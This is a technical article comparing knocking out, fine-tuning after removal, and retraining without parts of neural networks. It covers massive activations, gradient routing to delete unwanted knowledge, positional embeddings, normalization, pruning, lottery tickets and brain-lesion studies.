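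Godey and Artzi's models had fewer induction heads but copied better, whereas HAPAX had fewer induction heads and copied worse. The two studies are good evidence that these heads form because copying improves prediction, and that fewer form when something else does the copying. Godey and Artzi's models bear on whether a network needs induction heads to copy, while HAPAX bears on whether it needs copying to do other things.

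The lower loss probably comes mostly from a second route that the device opens for training signals to reach the rest of the network, not from the missing heads. An output layer has to compress a signal with one number for every token in the vocabulary into a much shorter list, and in Godey and Artzi's measurements it lost more than 99% of the signal's size. The copying device works with positions, which are far fewer, and kept up to 85% of the size early in a text. Two checks support this explanation. Blocking the training signal from the device to the rest of the network removed most of the benefit, and the device did not help models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary is too small to require this compression.

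### Massive activations

Building in a substitute also worked for massive activations, a feature that networks learn without anyone intending it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few numbers inside these models are far larger than the rest. They call an activation massive if its size is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, a layer produces about 40,000 activations for a short sentence, and at most four are massive. In one example, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. The model's massive activations always occupy the same two positions in a token's list of numbers, and they occur only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

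Massive activations also barely depend on the text. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations at the layer where they first appear, four in LLaMA2-7B and two in LLaMA2-13B, and changed nothing else. Perplexity in this table is the exponential of the average loss, so a value of 5.47 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between about five and a half equally likely tokens.

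| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Intact | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their average | 4.88 | 71.92% |

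Setting the same number of ordinary-sized activations to zero made no difference. This is probably the most extreme case on record of two replacement values giving opposite results. Both results are correct, and together they show that the network depends completely on a constant that carries almost no information about the text.

The constant seems to help attention work. In the layers after the massive activations appear, heads give most of their attention to the few tokens that carry them. A head's attention proportions must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to collect still has to attend to something, and a token with fixed, harmless content is a good place to put that attention. For example, if a head gives three earlier tokens equal scores of 0, each gets a third of its attention, even if none of them is useful. If there is also a fourth option with a score of 5, it gets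 98% of the attention and the other three share the remaining 2%.

Sun and colleagues tested this account by training networks that have such an option from the start. They gave each head one extra learned key *k*′ and value *v*′, which are the same for every text:

output = softmax(*Q* [*K*, *k*′]ᵀ / √*d*) [*V*, *v*′]

*Q*, *K* and *V* are the head's usual queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of a key. GPT-2 models trained with these explicit biases did not develop massive activations and performed as well as ordinary GPT-2 models.

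The retrained models perform just as well without massive activations, although setting these activations to zero in a trained model would suggest that they are indispensable. However, the retrained models have added biases that the originals lacked. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that a good language model must contain massive activations, but leaves open whether a network with standard attention and no added biases could do as well if something prevented massive activations from forming. The experiment also used a much smaller model than LLaMA2.

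In 2026, researchers were still arguing about whether massive activations have a function or are an artifact of how transformers are designed. Those who consider them an artifact can point out that a small design change removes them without loss of performance, and that nothing about language seems to require a value of 2,600 at the first full stop. There is similar evidence about the attention pattern that accompanies them. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu, Pang and colleagues trained models of up to a billion weights with a form of attention whose proportions need not add up to one, and the heads did not concentrate their attention on the first token.

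The collapse in the table is evidence that massive activations serve a function, since it is hard to explain if they are a mere by-product. Supporters of this view can also cite the explicit biases. If networks stop developing massive activations only when they are given a constant to use instead, they were presumably using the activations for the same purpose.

Both sides can be right, since "artifact" is mostly a claim about which architectures produce massive activations and "function" is mostly a claim about what they do in a network that has them. The main disagreement is over whether heads need some constant to attend to or only a way of doing nothing. The results with the other form of attention favour the second, although a head that ignores the first token might still rely on a large constant elsewhere. Either way, someone who wants to shrink or edit an existing LLaMA2 has to keep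 the massive activations.

### Confining a capability to chosen weights

The remaining approach gives up on keeping the feature out during training. Instead it tries to control where the feature forms, so that deleting it afterwards leaves a network much like one that never learned it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed this in *Gradient Routing* (2024), with the aim of removing dangerous knowledge from language models. The procedure has four steps:

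1. Set aside some weights, for example by adding extra units to a few layers.
2. Label the training examples that contain the knowledge to be removed.
3. Train on everything, but let the labelled examples change only the weights that were set aside.
4. Delete those weights, and if necessary train the rest briefly on ordinary data.

A small linear network shows what this achieves. Every example contains a signal *u*, and restricted examples also contain an unrelated signal *v*. The target is *u* for ordinary examples and *u* + *v* for restricted ones, and each signal has a mean square of 1. Two units both receive *u* and *v*, and the network adds their outputs. After ordinary training from weights of zero, each unit has a weight of 0.5 on both signals. Deleting the first unit therefore halves the network's response to both *u* and *v*, which damages the ordinary ability without removing the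 restricted one.

With routing, ordinary examples train the second unit and restricted examples train the first. If training on ordinary examples comes first, the second unit learns a weight of 1 on *u*, and only the first unit learns about *v*. Because of this routing, deleting the first unit leaves weights of 1 on *u* and 0 on *v*, the same network that training on ordinary examples alone would have produced.

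The obvious alternative to routing is to filter the restricted examples out of the data and train without them, which is the most direct form of retraining without. Routing becomes attractive when the labels contain mistakes. If 10% of the restricted examples are unlabelled, they remain in the filtered data, and with enough training the network still learns a weight of 1 on *v*, as it would without filtering. Under routing, the labelled 90% change the first unit and the unlabelled 10% change the second. Both groups reduce the same remaining error, so the first unit gets a weight of 0.9 on *v* and the second gets 0.1. Deleting the first unit leaves only the weight of 0.1, so the error on restricted examples is 0.81, compared with 0 for the filtered network and 1 for a network trained on no restricted examples.

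Experiments on language models broadly agree with this. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested a refined version by removing one language from a model trained on synthetic stories in two languages, and biology from a model trained on the English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, deletion gave a better balance than filtering between losing the unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest. Restoring the knowledge with further training took seven times as many steps as it did for a model whose knowledge had been suppressed after ordinary training.

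Relearning speed is the right test because a network that merely hides a capability should recover it much faster than one learning it for the first time. The sevenfold difference shows that deletion after routing does more than suppress the capability. It doesn't show that the resulting model is equivalent to one that never saw the data, which would require a comparison with a model trained on perfectly filtered text.

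There are two reasons to expect some gap. First, real knowledge does not divide as neatly as *u* and *v*. Biology shares vocabulary, facts and ways of reasoning with medicine and chemistry, so ordinary examples will teach some biology to the remaining weights, though they would also teach it to a model trained on filtered data. Second, the remaining weights learn while the set-aside weights still contribute to the output, and may come to rely on them. This co-adaptation is why the last step of the procedure above allows brief further training. Switching off the set-aside weights on ordinary examples reduces the problem. Like dropout applied to a single known part, it lets the network learn its ordinary tasks in the same condition it will be in after the deletion.

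## Removing modules: layers, heads, normalization and positional embeddings

A designer can leave a module out of a network, so researchers can measure *K*, *F* and *R* for it, but few studies measure all three on the same network. In studies that report both recovery training and retraining, the retrained network is often worse, even though *R* ≤ *F* under ideal conditions.

### Positional embeddings

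Attention takes no account of word order by itself, because a head scores each token by its content. Designers therefore add positional embeddings. Most current language models use the rotary kind, which turns each token's query and key through an angle proportional to the token's position. The score that token *i* gives to token *j* is then

*s*_ij = *q*_i · *R*^(*j*−*i*) *k*_j / √*d*

where *R* (not the retraining cost here) is the rotation for one position and *d* is the length of a key. The score depends on what the two tokens contain and how far apart they are.

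Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, trained language models with 494 million weights for 16,000 steps, or about 16 billion tokens of web text. They removed the rotary positional embeddings at different points in training, then trained each model for the remaining steps without them.

| Steps with rotations | Steps without | Perplexity on new text |
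|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0 | 21.72 |
| 14,000 | 2,000 | 21.73 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 22.42 |
| 0 | 16,000 | 23.77 |

The model that lost its rotations for the last 2,000 steps matched the model that kept them. The model that never had them ended with a perplexity about 9% higher. Both models without rotations had the same architecture and number of training steps, so good weights for that architecture exist, but training from a random start did not find them in 16,000 steps. This result refutes the claim that no weights work well without rotations, but supports the weaker claim that networks trained without them from the start do worse.

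Each perplexity comes from a single run, so the difference of 0.01 is not meaningful. The gap of 2 is more credible, because the model without rotations did worse throughout training and earlier studies had found the same. The second row is also confounded, because its last 2,000 steps used a new learning-rate schedule that peaked at more than three times the original rate. No recipe kept the rotations and restarted training this way, so the restart may account for part of the recovery.

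Gelberg and colleagues also removed the rotations from SmolLM, a model with 360 million weights already trained on 600 billion tokens. Training it on fewer than 5 billion more tokens restored over 95% of its performance on six sets of reasoning questions. Removing the rotations is useful for long texts, because rotations for distances that never occurred in training impair the model. In texts twice as long as those it was trained on, SmolLM found a hidden number 75% of the time without rotations, compared with 48% for the best method that kept and rescaled them.

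### Why attention learns position slowly

A model without positional embeddings can still represent position if each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly, and the first token has a value of 1 while all others have 0. The head outputs 1/2 at the second position and 1/100 at the hundredth, so later layers can compute each token's position from this output. Gelberg and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that the first attention layer can reconstruct positions exactly, but learning to do so is difficult.

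If three identical tokens appear in a row and there are no rotations, the third token gives all three the same score, and each gets a third of its attention whatever the head's query and key weights are. Changing those weights doesn't change the shares, so the weights get no training signal. With a rotation of 60 degrees per position and queries and keys of length 1, and ignoring the factor √*d*, the scores for the current token, the one before and the one before that are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, which give shares of 55%, 33% and 12%. Doubling the length of the query changes the shares to 71%, 26% and 4%. The weights now affect the shares, so training can adjust them.

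The starting representations of all tokens are small random numbers close to one another, so an untrained model processes real text almost as if it repeated a single token. Gelberg and colleagues prove that without positional embeddings, the representations stay nearly uniform through every layer. Both a head's preference for particular positions and the training signal that could create one stay below a constant times the initial spread of the representations.

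They also measured the signal at the start of training for two common patterns, attending to the current token and attending to the previous one. It was far weaker without rotations, and the difference grew in deeper layers. Induction heads depend on heads that attend to the previous token, so a delay in forming previous-token heads probably delays other abilities too.

RoBERTa, a 2019 model from Facebook, reads all the tokens of a text at once, so it lacks the clue to position that a model gets from attending only to earlier tokens. Without positional embeddings, swapping two words in its input only swaps their outputs, whatever the weights. Retraining therefore can't make up for the missing embeddings on tasks that need word order.

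In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022), Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model that other researchers had trained without position embeddings. A simple classifier given the model's representations of two words could not tell which came first (50% accuracy, against 82% for the ordinary model). On a reading task that requires filling in a missing name, the model without position embeddings scored 23.8, against 73.5 for the ordinary model.

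Adding position embeddings just before fine-tuning (later training for particular tasks) did not repair the model. Only one of the five tasks improved, and adding random noise also improved that task slightly. Ravishankar and colleagues also took the ordinary model, replaced its learned embeddings with standard fixed ones, and fine-tuned it. Its scores dropped significantly, although the new embeddings marked position adequately. The other weights had adapted to the learned embeddings, and there was too little fine-tuning data to change that.

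### Layer normalization

Transformers normalize each token's activity before every attention block and every MLP block. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the standard deviation *σ* in these steps with a constant, its average over many tokens. They kept the mean subtraction and the learned constants, so "removal" here means removing normalization's only nonlinear step.

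Replacing every *σ* with a constant at once "irreparably breaks" GPT-2, according to the paper. One likely reason is that the first token of a text had activations close to ten times as large as those of other tokens in GPT-2 Medium. A constant scale that suits the other tokens would leave the first token's activations far too large for the next layer.

Baroni and colleagues therefore removed one normalization step at a time and trained the model briefly before removing the next. They started with the steps before the blocks of ordinary units, then removed those that feed the attention heads, and finally the one before the output. An extra term in the loss kept *σ* similar from token to token. The process took 300 training steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest, which has 1.5 billion weights.

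The controls were the intact models, trained further for the same number of steps with the same learning rates. Losses were measured on new text from the collection used for that training.

| Model | Original | Trained further, normalization kept | Trained further, normalization removed | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
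| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Every model without normalization did better than the original GPT-2, but the control shows that the improvement came from the further training. The last column gives the increase in loss from removing normalization, where a gap of 0.025 means that the right token gets about 2.5% less probability. Longer training did not close the gap, so normalization seems to give a small benefit that these models cannot make up in another way.

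The average also hides rare failures. On The Pile, a more varied dataset, GPT-2 XL without normalization had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. After Baroni and colleagues removed sequences with tokens that never appear in the training data, the gap in average loss was again 0.025.

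The new models also work differently inside. The first token's activity shrank to about the size of the other tokens', although 45% of heads still gave it at least 30% of their attention, down from 55%. Knocking out three units that regulate GPT-2 Medium's confidence through the last normalization step raised the original model's loss but left the new model's loss unchanged. Someone who studies the new model in place of GPT-2 would therefore miss this function. In the new models, however, a head's direct effect on a logit is exactly the term it adds, because removing the head no longer changes the scale of everything else. In the original GPT-2 Small, the usual estimate, which treats the scale as fixed, was off by about half the size of the true effect.

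Baroni and colleagues do not report anyone running the matching retraining experiment at this scale. They cite small experimental language models that other researchers trained without normalization, but they expect training without it to fail for large models. Another group trained models with a fixed S-shaped function in place of normalization. Because that function is a substitute, their results do not show how well a network would perform if trained without either.

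### Whole layers

A residual network adds each block's output to its input, like a transformer, and a plain network does not. With two blocks *f*₁ and *f*₂ and input *y*₀, the outputs are

plain: *f*₂(*f*₁(*y*₀))

residual: *y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀) + *f*₂(*y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀))

Deleting the first block of a plain two-block network leaves *f*₂(*y*₀), so the second block receives a kind of input it never received in training. The same deletion in a residual network leaves *y*₀ + *f*₂(*y*₀), which lacks one term but still includes the original input, *y*₀.

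Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared plain and residual networks on CIFAR-10. Deleting any single layer of a plain 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, deleting one block made no noticeable difference unless it was one of the few that shrink the image, and deleting one of those reduced accuracy only modestly.

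Veit and colleagues explain this by counting routes through the network. The input can pass through each block or around it, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ routes, and deleting one block removes half of them. Deleting blocks mostly removes the long routes. With ten blocks gone, about 10% of the routes that pass through ten blocks survive, but only 0.04% of those that pass through 27. They also measured how much training signal each length of route carried and found that nearly all of it came through routes of 5 to 17 blocks. The routes are not really separate, since *f*₂ is not linear and acts on the sum of *y*₀ and *f*₁(*y*₀), so the count is more a helpful simplification than an exact description.

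Tolerance to deletion also has limits. Removing ten blocks raised the error rate from 6.1% to around 20%, though Veit and colleagues call this a slight drop in performance. Removing twenty caused a severe drop.

They then trained a new network that used a random 23 of its 54 blocks for each batch, so that the training signal passed only through short routes. Its error was 5.96%, which is within noise of the full network's 6.10%. This tested retraining without long routes, but not retraining without a given block, because every block still received training. The ease of deleting one block also doesn't suggest that designers could use fewer layers in general, since residual networks do better with more layers.

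Stochastic depth, a training method that skips random blocks much as dropout switches off random units, made the network only slightly more tolerant of deletion, so the tolerance comes mostly from the architecture.

Language models share that architecture. When McGrath and colleagues knocked out single layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, the later layers compensated for much of the loss. Gromov and colleagues reported in 2024 that open models such as Llama 2 could lose up to half their layers with little drop in accuracy on question sets, provided that the remaining layers were trained a little further. This shows how well the models recover after layers are removed, but not how well a model with half the layers would do if it had trained that way from the start.

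### Attention heads

The most direct comparison of recovery training with retraining comes from *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019), which examines the attention heads of a transformer that translates English into Russian. Of its 144 heads, 48 attend within the English sentence, 48 within the Russian produced so far, and 48 from the Russian to the English.

They multiplied the output of each head by a gate *g*, a number between 0 and 1, and added a penalty on the expected number of open gates:

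loss = translation loss + *λ* Σ (1 − P(*g* = 0))

Voita and colleagues continued training the fully trained model with this loss. The gates settled at almost fully open or fully closed, and a larger *λ* closed more of them. The other weights adjusted as the gates closed, so the experiment measures the drop in performance after recovery and does not separately measure the drop from knocking out heads alone. They then trained new networks from random weights with exactly the heads that had survived in each layer. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100.

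| Text | Heads left | Pruned from the trained model | Same layout trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, a standard translation collection | 144 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Film subtitles | 144 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| | 104 | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| | 61 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| | 28 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

The pruned network did better in all seven comparisons, and its advantage was largest when few heads remained. The networks with 144 heads are the intact models, so both columns show the same score for them. The seven results are not independent, because the pruned networks for each collection came from one trained model, and a difference of 0.01 or 0.15 could easily be chance. The pruned networks also had more training in total. Still, the pattern is clear enough to conclude that a layout of heads that works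 well after pruning is harder to train from scratch.

Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn the important roles when there are few of them from the start. The last heads to be pruned had recognisable functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject. When very few heads remained, some that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. Functions could also have moved to another part of the model, so in a separate experiment Voita and colleagues pruned the heads that process the English sentence while keeping the part that generates the Russian frozen. Ten of the 48 heads were then enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model.

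Michel and colleagues removed heads at test time with no further training in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), and also found that many could be removed with little loss in performance. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) interprets the two results together as a sign of redundancy. A small artificial model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) gives an idea of how much redundancy to expect. The number of heads that could be removed from it without much loss was close to the total number of heads minus the number of hidden features in the data. With eight heads and three features, about five heads would be spare.

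### The three costs side by side

A dash in this table marks a cost for which these studies give no figure.

| Module and network | *K* | *F* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary positional embeddings, language model with 494 million weights | – | 0.0005 loss | 0.090 loss |
| Position embeddings, RoBERTa | – | – | 49.7 points on the reading task |
| Layer normalization, GPT-2 XL | Model breaks | 0.025 loss | – |
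| One block, 110-layer residual network | Hardly any for most blocks | – | – |
| One layer, plain 15-layer network | Accuracy falls to chance | – | – |
| 118 of 144 heads, translation into Russian (WMT) | – | 0.70 BLEU | 1.19 BLEU |

No row of the table is complete, but *R* is larger than *F* in both rows that have the two values. A large *R* may therefore mean that the module helps a network learn, even if a trained network hardly needs it. Gelberg and colleagues call positional embeddings a "temporary scaffold" for this reason.

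### Pruning and lottery tickets

Engineers have argued about *F* and *R* for years, because pruning a large network would be wasted effort if the small one trained equally well by itself. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) examined structured pruning, which removes whole filters or layers and leaves an ordinary but smaller network. For all the leading methods it tested, fine-tuning the pruned network gave accuracy comparable to or worse than training the same architecture from random weights. It concluded that inherited weights are typically of no use to the small network, and that the value of pruning lies in finding a good architecture.

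*Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reached the opposite conclusion about filter pruning. It kept the earlier study's best from-scratch results but fine-tuned the pruned networks with better learning-rate schedules, for example 90 epochs starting at 0.01 and decaying. The pruned ResNet-34 networks then beat those trained from scratch, even though the pruning method simply removed the filters with the smallest weights. The earlier study had apparently overestimated *F* by stopping recovery training too soon or using a poor learning rate. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) also reports that several newer methods beat training from random weights, particularly those that adjust the weights and the choice of what to remove at the same time.

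Meanwhile, Frankle and Carbin had found that random weights are not all alike. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), they proposed that a large network contains small subnetworks that can match it when trained alone, and called these winning tickets. The procedure to find one is as follows:

1. Start a network from random weights, and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network and delete the individual weights that end up smallest.
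3. Reset the surviving weights to their values in the copy.
4. Train this sparse network by itself.

The sparse network reached accuracy comparable to the full network's in a similar number of steps. When the surviving connections received new random weights instead, the network learned more slowly and did worse. A winning ticket is thus a combination of connections and starting weights.

Starting weights can matter in one experiment and not in another, as a small example shows. A network adds up the outputs of its units, each of which outputs *wx* if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network is trained to output *x*, and its inputs *x* are all positive with a mean square of 1. A unit that starts with a small positive weight learns, but one that starts with a negative weight always outputs zero, so it gets no training signal and never changes. Each starting weight is equally likely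 to be positive or negative, and training fails only when all of them are negative.

| Units at the start | Chance that training fails | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.03 |

Suppose a five-unit network has trained successfully. Deleting all but one working unit and training further gives a loss of zero, so *F* is zero. Resetting that unit to its starting weight and training again also gives a loss of zero, because that starting weight was positive. But a single unit with a new random weight fails half the time, so *R* averages 0.5. With three units instead of one, a new random start fails only one time in eight, so the inherited weights hardly seem to matter.

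This is one reason both findings can be true. Structured pruning usually leaves a fairly wide network, which has many chances of a good initialization. Lottery-ticket experiments delete individual weights, often most of them, and the sparse, irregular connections that remain have fewer chances.

*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* also compares a network's *final* weights with new random ones, whereas Frankle and Carbin compare its *starting* weights with new random ones. The results depend on the training recipe too. If units in the example passed on 1% of a negative sum instead of zero, every start would eventually succeed. In real networks, *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* reports that winning tickets lost their advantage with a well-chosen learning rate.

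Frankle and colleagues qualified the original hypothesis in 2019. In larger networks, resetting the weights to their initial values no longer worked, but resetting them to values from early in training did. This fits the results on positional embeddings, where the first part of training also mattered most. In *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024), Liu, Zhang and colleagues still list efficiency and scale as open problems, and note that researchers have no agreed experimental setting, which makes results hard to compare.

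### What else retraining changes

A network retrained without some of its parts may have fewer weights than the original, and some of the loss in quality may come from the smaller size. Each head in the translation model has 131,072 weights, so removing 118 heads takes away about 15 million. Designers can keep the size constant by dividing the same number of weights among fewer heads. Voita and colleagues cite such a comparison, in which eight heads scored almost 1 BLEU higher than a single head in a model of the same size. That experiment measures the value of splitting attention into heads, whereas removing heads with their weights measures the combined value of the heads and their capacity. Removing rotary embeddings leaves the size unchanged because they have no weights.

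Removing a module also changes the course of training, sometimes by enough to decide the result. When Gelberg and colleagues trained SmolLM without its rotary positional embeddings at a learning rate of 0.001, the loss became unstable and ended at 6.33. Normalizing the queries and keys lowered the final loss to 2.50. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the same normalization changed the final loss by only about 0.03. A researcher who had tried only the higher rate, without normalizing queries and keys, would have concluded that the model needed positional embeddings.

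Retraining also adds random variation between runs. In the example with one unit, *R* is 0 or 1 depending on the draw and averages 0.5 over many runs. A knock-out avoids this variation because it compares a network with a damaged copy of itself.

Engineers have usually tuned the learning rate, starting weights and other settings for the design that includes the module, so a network trained without it is at a disadvantage.

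## Lesions, silencing and gene knockouts in biology

Machine learning borrowed the knock-out from physiology, along with the practice of inferring a part's function from the effects of damaging it. Physiologists have since found that switching off part of a brain for an hour, destroying it in a trained animal and destroying it before training can lead to opposite conclusions about what the part does.

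### From a deficit to a function

Damage to region A may stop an animal from doing task 1 only because task 1 is harder than the others, although the simplest inference is that A contributes to task 1. Suppose tasks 1 and 2 use the same resource, and task 1 needs 80% of it while task 2 needs 50%. Any damage that leaves 60% of the resource will prevent task 1 and spare task 2, even though no region is specific to either.

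A *double dissociation* answers this objection. Damage to A disrupts task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to B does the reverse. Damage to a single shared resource cannot produce both results, because any loss large enough to disrupt task 2 would also disrupt task 1. In the standard example, the patient known as H.M. could no longer form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he could still repeat a short list of digits. The patient K.F., whom Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described in 1970, could repeat only one or two digits but learned normally over longer periods. Many psychologists concluded that short-term and long-term memory depend on separate systems.

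The inference needs several premises:

- The damage removes what the part contributed and leaves everything else working as before.
- Nothing reorganises between the damage and the test.
- The patients' brains worked alike before the damage, since the two halves of a double dissociation usually come from different people.
- Each task isolates one function, so that failing the task reveals which function is missing.
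- Functions occupy separate parts, so that a selective deficit points to a part with a dedicated role.

Knocking out part of a trained neural network satisfies two of these premises by design. The weights are frozen, so nothing reorganises between tests, and the researcher can damage identical copies of one network. The other premises are as doubtful for networks as for brains.

### Dissociations without dedicated parts

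In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), the psychologist David Plaut examined the premise about separate parts using a network that he and Shallice had built to model reading aloud. The network works out a word's meaning from its letters, then its pronunciation from its meaning. For every word, a direct route from letters to meaning produces a rough guess, and a "clean-up" loop then pulls that guess towards the nearest meaning the network has learned.

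Damage to the network's direct route harmed its performance on abstract words more than on concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up loop harmed concrete words more. Brain-damaged patients show both patterns. The network has no separate stores for concrete and abstract words, though a neuropsychologist could easily have inferred them from these patterns. Concrete words have many more features of meaning in the model, so the loop can repair them well when the direct route is faulty, but they also depend on the loop more. Abstract words get less help from the loop, so damage to the direct route harms them more.

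The dissociation still correctly indicated that the two damaged places have different roles, but it was misleading about what those roles were. Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place varied widely in their effects, so a single unusual patient is weak evidence about how the system is organised.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the lesion method to a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Atari games console, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether the simulated chip could still start each of three games. Of these removals, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games from starting, and the rest stopped one or two.

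Some transistors were therefore necessary only for Donkey Kong and others only for Space Invaders, which is the pattern of a double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor "grossly misleading", because transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that a particular game may or may not need. AlexNet's bed unit is a milder example of the same problem. It responds to beds, but removing it reduced accuracy most on youth hostels.

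The lesions correctly identified which transistors this chip needs for each game. The error comes from treating a game as one function, when each game uses many. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more meaningful if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. They add that neuroscientists can rarely find a behaviour that needs only one aspect of the brain.

### Silencing a region or destroying it

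Silencing temporarily switches off a brain region, for example with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues compared silencing with permanent lesions in two species.

| Region | Learned skill | Region silenced | Region destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex, rats | Pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart | Severe loss of timing and of the usual paw movements | No effect when tested 5 to 10 days later |
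| Nif, a small area in the forebrain of zebra finches | The male's courtship song | Song broke down into something like a young bird's babbling | Song close to normal when singing resumed two days later |

The five silenced rats lost the use of far less tissue than the lesioned rats, and on only one side of the brain, but they performed much worse. Otchy and colleagues then destroyed the motor cortex of one of these five rats, and ten days later it performed as it had before. In five other rats, they stimulated the motor cortex with light during the task, too weakly to cause movement at rest. This also disrupted the skill, so silencing was not the only change in activity that could do so.

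In the birds, Nif sends signals to an area called HVC, which sets the timing of the song. Birds with a silenced Nif sang like birds that have lost HVC, even though the drug had not spread to HVC. The same dose injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect.

To see what happened in the first hours after a lesion, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC's background activity fell at once and then recovered over several hours. The birds began singing again after about an hour, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. By the second day, the song had returned to its original form. A lesion therefore does the same kind of harm as silencing, but in the other lesioned birds the harm had passed by the time they were ready to sing.

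Otchy and colleagues attribute the recovery to homeostasis, the tendency of neurons to restore their usual level of activity. They simulated HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next. Without Nif's input, many neurons did not reach their firing threshold, so the chain ran slowly and often stopped early. Lowering the thresholds restored the chain. Real birds sang more slowly and broke off early after the lesion, as the simulation had predicted, though Otchy and colleagues say other mechanisms could be responsible.

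The effect resembles that of replacement values in a neural network. HVC seems to have needed excitation from Nif more than information about the song. Setting that input to zero was disastrous, as it is for the massive activations in LLaMA2. The adjusted thresholds did roughly what a fitted constant does in Li and Janson's method. Otchy and colleagues call a role like Nif's *permissive*, and call a region *instructive* if it supplies essential information or computation that the rest of the system lacks.

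Recovery alone doesn't show which role a region had. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that the region may never have been directly involved, or another region may have taken over from it. The first explanation fits the rats and finches better, because their skills returned in each animal's own distinctive form without practice. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023), researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The song was disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then returned almost unchanged, but some of the activity in HVC stayed abnormal, so an animal can recover a behaviour without its brain producing it the same way as before.

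Temporary interference also doesn't always exaggerate a region's importance. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025), researchers directed 200-millisecond pulses of light at Nif's connections in HVC. The pulses changed HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds but left the songs of four singing birds unchanged. A pulse that short disturbs the circuit much less than silencing all of Nif, so this result doesn't conflict with the effects of silencing it.

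### Needed to learn a skill but not to perform it

Biologists can also remove a region before training. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, the source of Otchy's lesion results for rats, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) destroyed the motor cortex of some rats after they had learned the lever task and of others before they started. The trained rats performed as before on their first day back, but the untrained ones never acquired the precise movements the task requires. The comparison involved 11 lesioned and 15 intact rats, according to slides by Ölveczky (2015), whose laboratory ran the study. Kawai and colleagues suggest that the motor cortex "tutors" deeper parts of the brain, which can then perform the skill alone.

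By analogy, *K* is large for this region and skill, *F* is about zero and *R* is large. *F* was also smaller than *R* for rotary positional embeddings in language models. In both cases, the part matters more for learning than for later performance.

This result depends on the task. In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* (2015), researchers silenced the cortex of animals that had learned to reach for a food pellet, and found that the animals needed it to start and carry out the reach. They suggest that the cortex is necessary for reaching for an object but not for timing a lever press. They acknowledge that silencing may differ from a lesion.

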